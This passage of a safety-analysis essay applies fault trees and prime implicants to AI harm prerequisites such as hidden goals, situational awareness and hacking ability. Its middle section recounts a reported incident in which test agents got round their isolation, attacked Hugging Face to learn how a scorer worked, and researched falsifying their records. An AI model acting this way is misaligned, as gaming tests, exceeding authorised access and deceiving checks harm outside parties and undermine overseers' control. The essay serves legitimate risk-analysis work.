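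Leveson's example is the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed "R" into the flight computer, where that letter stood for a different radio beacon. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the clearance request led to the pilot typing "R", from the crew's haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. In formal logic, each fully explains the sequence, so competent analysts could draw quite different trees for the same crash.

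She also points to accidents in which every component met its specified requirements. The Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost this way, because of how their components interacted. More recently, Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, says that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are "no longer complete". Her alternative extends the old assumptions instead of discarding them, and treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including its managers.

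The criticism applies only partly to a tree of AI prerequisites. Most of the tree's leaves are abilities that work as they should, so an analyst who draws the tree is already considering more than broken parts. A combination of conditions that produces the harm can also be added to the tree as a cut set once somebody has identified it, but identifying it is difficult.

Gradual decline is harder to capture in a tree. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, years of cost cutting at the chemical plant had reduced staff, delayed maintenance and shut off refrigeration, until almost any slip could have set off a major accident. An AI company in a hurry could let its oversight, safeguards against misuse and controls on the model weaken together. A tree can include each of these as a leaf, but someone who checks one leaf a year may not notice that all of them are getting worse for the same reason.

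### Guarding against routes nobody listed

The best protection is a prerequisite so broad that unlisted routes need it too. Let O mean that the model can affect anything outside a closed environment, and let U stand for all the unlisted routes. If every route needs O,

Φ = O ∧ ((G ∧ A ∧ H) ∨ (G ∧ C) ∨ (M ∧ K) ∨ U)

and {O} is a path set whatever U turns out to contain. The developer no longer needs a complete list, only an argument that the harm can't happen without O. But customers want models that can do things in the world, so O is usually present. When it is supposed to be absent, the whole argument depends on one finding.

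Without O, U is joined to the listed routes by an OR gate, and every path set has to contain U. Writing U into the tree makes this visible, but two experiments suggest that U is still hard to assess. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports that people shown different versions of a fault tree for a car that fails to start were "quite insensitive" to omissions, and judged a branch more important when it was split in two. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that when branches are removed, people don't transfer all of those branches' probability to the branch marked "all other". An estimate of U's probability is therefore likely to be too low, especially if the rest of the tree is detailed.

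A second team can search for routes without seeing the first team's list, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 and the teams have found 18, so about 12 are missing. Both estimates are probably too low, because some routes are harder to imagine than others and both teams will tend to miss those.

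The second team should preferably also use a different method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) observes that AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), based on Leveson's approach, maps who or what controls each process and then examines how the commands and feedback could go wrong. Mylius applied it to a published scenario about controlling an untrusted AI agent and concluded that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He recommends it as a check on existing methods and doesn't claim it makes a list complete.

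The timing of a team's search for unlisted routes also matters. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases for AI that treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong just before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. The paper is also sceptical of the prosecution-style risk cases that Clymer and colleagues recommend. Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history calls for caution, but people writing a risk case would still have a motive to look for routes that the developer would rather not find.

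Developers can also narrow the top event. "Severe harm via scheming" has fewer routes than "severe harm", so an analyst is less likely to miss one. But the harms outside the narrower event still need their own trees, and two trees can both omit the same route, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

That month, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents it was testing from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The test designers had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents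 still tried to get a passing score. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

If an analyst had drawn two trees before the tests, one for harm by a model with a hidden long-term goal and the other for harm by a malicious user, the second wouldn't have contained the route, because the people running the tests had no wish to attack Hugging Face and so M was absent. The first tree fits little better, because passing the test was close to what OpenAI had asked the agents to do, and nothing in METR's account requires an aim that outlasted the test. Some agents researched how to falsify their own records, but wherever METR saw them give a reason, they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

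An analyst using the six-prerequisite tree who had shown that G (a lasting unintended goal) and M were absent would have declared the harm impossible, even though this route remained open. Let F mean that a model will go beyond what its developers have authorised in order to get a good score. The missing route is then roughly {F, C}. The four path sets that contain C still rule out the harm when this route is included, but {G, M} and {G, K} each need F or C added.

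The attack shows that the route exists. It didn't cause harm on the scale of the example's top event, so it doesn't refute a prediction that such harm was impossible. Researchers could have imagined F, because they had long known that models exploit flaws in how people score them, and Apollo Research's findings on reward-seeking supported this. The scale of the attack was less predictable. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A test of a single agent could therefore have put C below a threshold that the group exceeded.

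An analyst could have covered the route by defining G more broadly, as any aim the developers didn't intend, however brief. But G would then be present in any model that has cheated on a test, and {G, M} would be useless for most current models. O would also have covered the route, since the agents had to reach another company's systems. But a developer who took the agents' isolation as evidence that O was absent would have been wrong. With a broad prerequisite, the analysis depends less on the list of routes and more on the evidence that the one prerequisite is absent.

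METR's judgement about motive is uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the models they studied would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiry is good evidence for a route that needs no hidden long-term goal, but it doesn't show that these models lacked such a goal.

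### When a missing ability does harm

In the tree so far, the absence of a prerequisite never causes harm. Now put a model in a critical role, such as running part of a power grid (R), and suppose that it will do large-scale harm by mistake if it doesn't understand its own situation. It might take a live system for an exercise, for example. The absence of A now opens a route:

Φ = (G ∧ A ∧ H) ∨ (G ∧ C) ∨ (M ∧ K) ∨ (R ∧ ¬A)

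{A, C, K} is no longer enough to protect people. The absence of all three still blocks the three old routes, but if the model has the role, the absence of A completes the new route. Adding R to the set restores the protection, because a model without the role can't make the mistake.

The failure of {G, M} is harder to see. It passes the usual one-state test for a path set, because Φ is 0 when G and M are 0 and everything else is 1. But if A is also 0, Φ is 1.

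The rule of counting undecided prerequisites as present fails for the same reason. A developer who hasn't settled whether the model has A would set it to 1, which closes the new route in the analysis, so both values have to be tried here. Stronger evidence that A is absent can even raise the probability of harm. If A is absent with 90% probability and the model certainly has the critical role, the probability of harm is about 90%. If there is only a 10% chance that the model has the role, and the other doubts are 10% as before, the probability is 10.9%, compared with 2.1% for the original tree.

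Engineers call such a tree non-coherent. Beeson and Andrews (2003) note in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* that non-coherent systems do occur, and that repairing a component in one can contribute to a failure. Andrews (2008) explains in *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis* that most engineers still discourage NOT gates because they can make a tree non-coherent and harder to analyse.

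### Prime implicants

A list of things that are present can't describe the new route, so minimal cut sets are no longer enough. Prime implicants replace them. An implicant is a combination of conditions, each stating that a prerequisite is present or that it is absent, that is enough for the top event. It is prime if it stops being enough when any condition is dropped. The example has five:

| Prime implicant | How the harm occurs |
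|---|---|
| G, A and H present | The model pursues its own goal unnoticed |
| G and C present | The model pursues its own goal by breaking in |
| M and K present | A malicious user gets the help he needs |
| R present, A absent | The model makes a mistake in a critical role |
| G, H and R present | One of two routes is open, whether or not A is present |

The formula doesn't show the last one. Suppose a model has an unintended goal, can hide its actions and holds a critical role. The first route is complete if the model has A, and the fourth is complete if it lacks A, so no test of A could show that the model is safe.

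Path sets need a similar extension. A combination of findings rules out the harm exactly when it contradicts at least one condition in every prime implicant, and a finding that something is present can now contradict a condition too. There are ten minimal combinations. Six consist of an old path set plus the absence of R. The other four consist of {G, M}, {G, K}, {H, C, M} or {H, C, K} plus the presence of A. The remaining old path sets, {A, C, M} and {A, C, K}, can't be combined with the presence of A because they require its absence.

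An analyst can avoid this extra work by being more pessimistic. Teaching slides from the University of Nottingham give a rule called "No Miracles". In their example, a fire starts if a valve fails open and gas reaches an ignition source. A blocked pipe would stop the gas, so strictly the fire also requires the pipe not to be blocked. The rule is to assume that the pipe works normally rather than count on a lucky blockage. Here the analyst would similarly drop ¬A from the last route and treat every model in a critical role as dangerous. The tree is then coherent again, and its path sets are the six old ones with R added. However, a developer then gets no credit for a model that understands its situation well.

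### Abilities that both cause and prevent harm

Situational awareness is the clearest case of an ability that can both cause and prevent harm. Leveson describes a similar problem among human operators, who now mostly supervise automated equipment and make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state. The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital likewise happened without anyone intending harm.

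The Hugging Face attack also involved a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. If they had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. They would probably have cheated instead, which is also bad but affects fewer people.

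Lacking C can also do harm. A model that guards a computer network has to recognise intrusions, and much of the knowledge this takes would also help it break in. The same is true of K. A model that knows little biology gives a malicious user less help, but it may also be worse at recognising that a harmless-looking question is part of a plan to make a weapon. It is harder to think of a mistake that a model would avoid by being good at hiding its actions, so {H, C, K} may be easier to combine with safe operation than {A, C, K}.

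Treating A as a single leaf often overstates the conflict, because these abilities come in degrees. A model may need only a little awareness to know that a system is live, and much more to carry out a long deception. If so, the analyst can split A into two leaves, one for each threshold, and look for a model that falls between them. Such a model has enough awareness to avoid the mistake but too little for the deception, so both routes that depend on A are closed. The gap between the thresholds may be narrow, and in some roles avoiding the mistake may take more awareness than the deception does. In that case, the developer can either keep the model out of the role or stop relying on the absence of A and rely on the absence of G or H instead.
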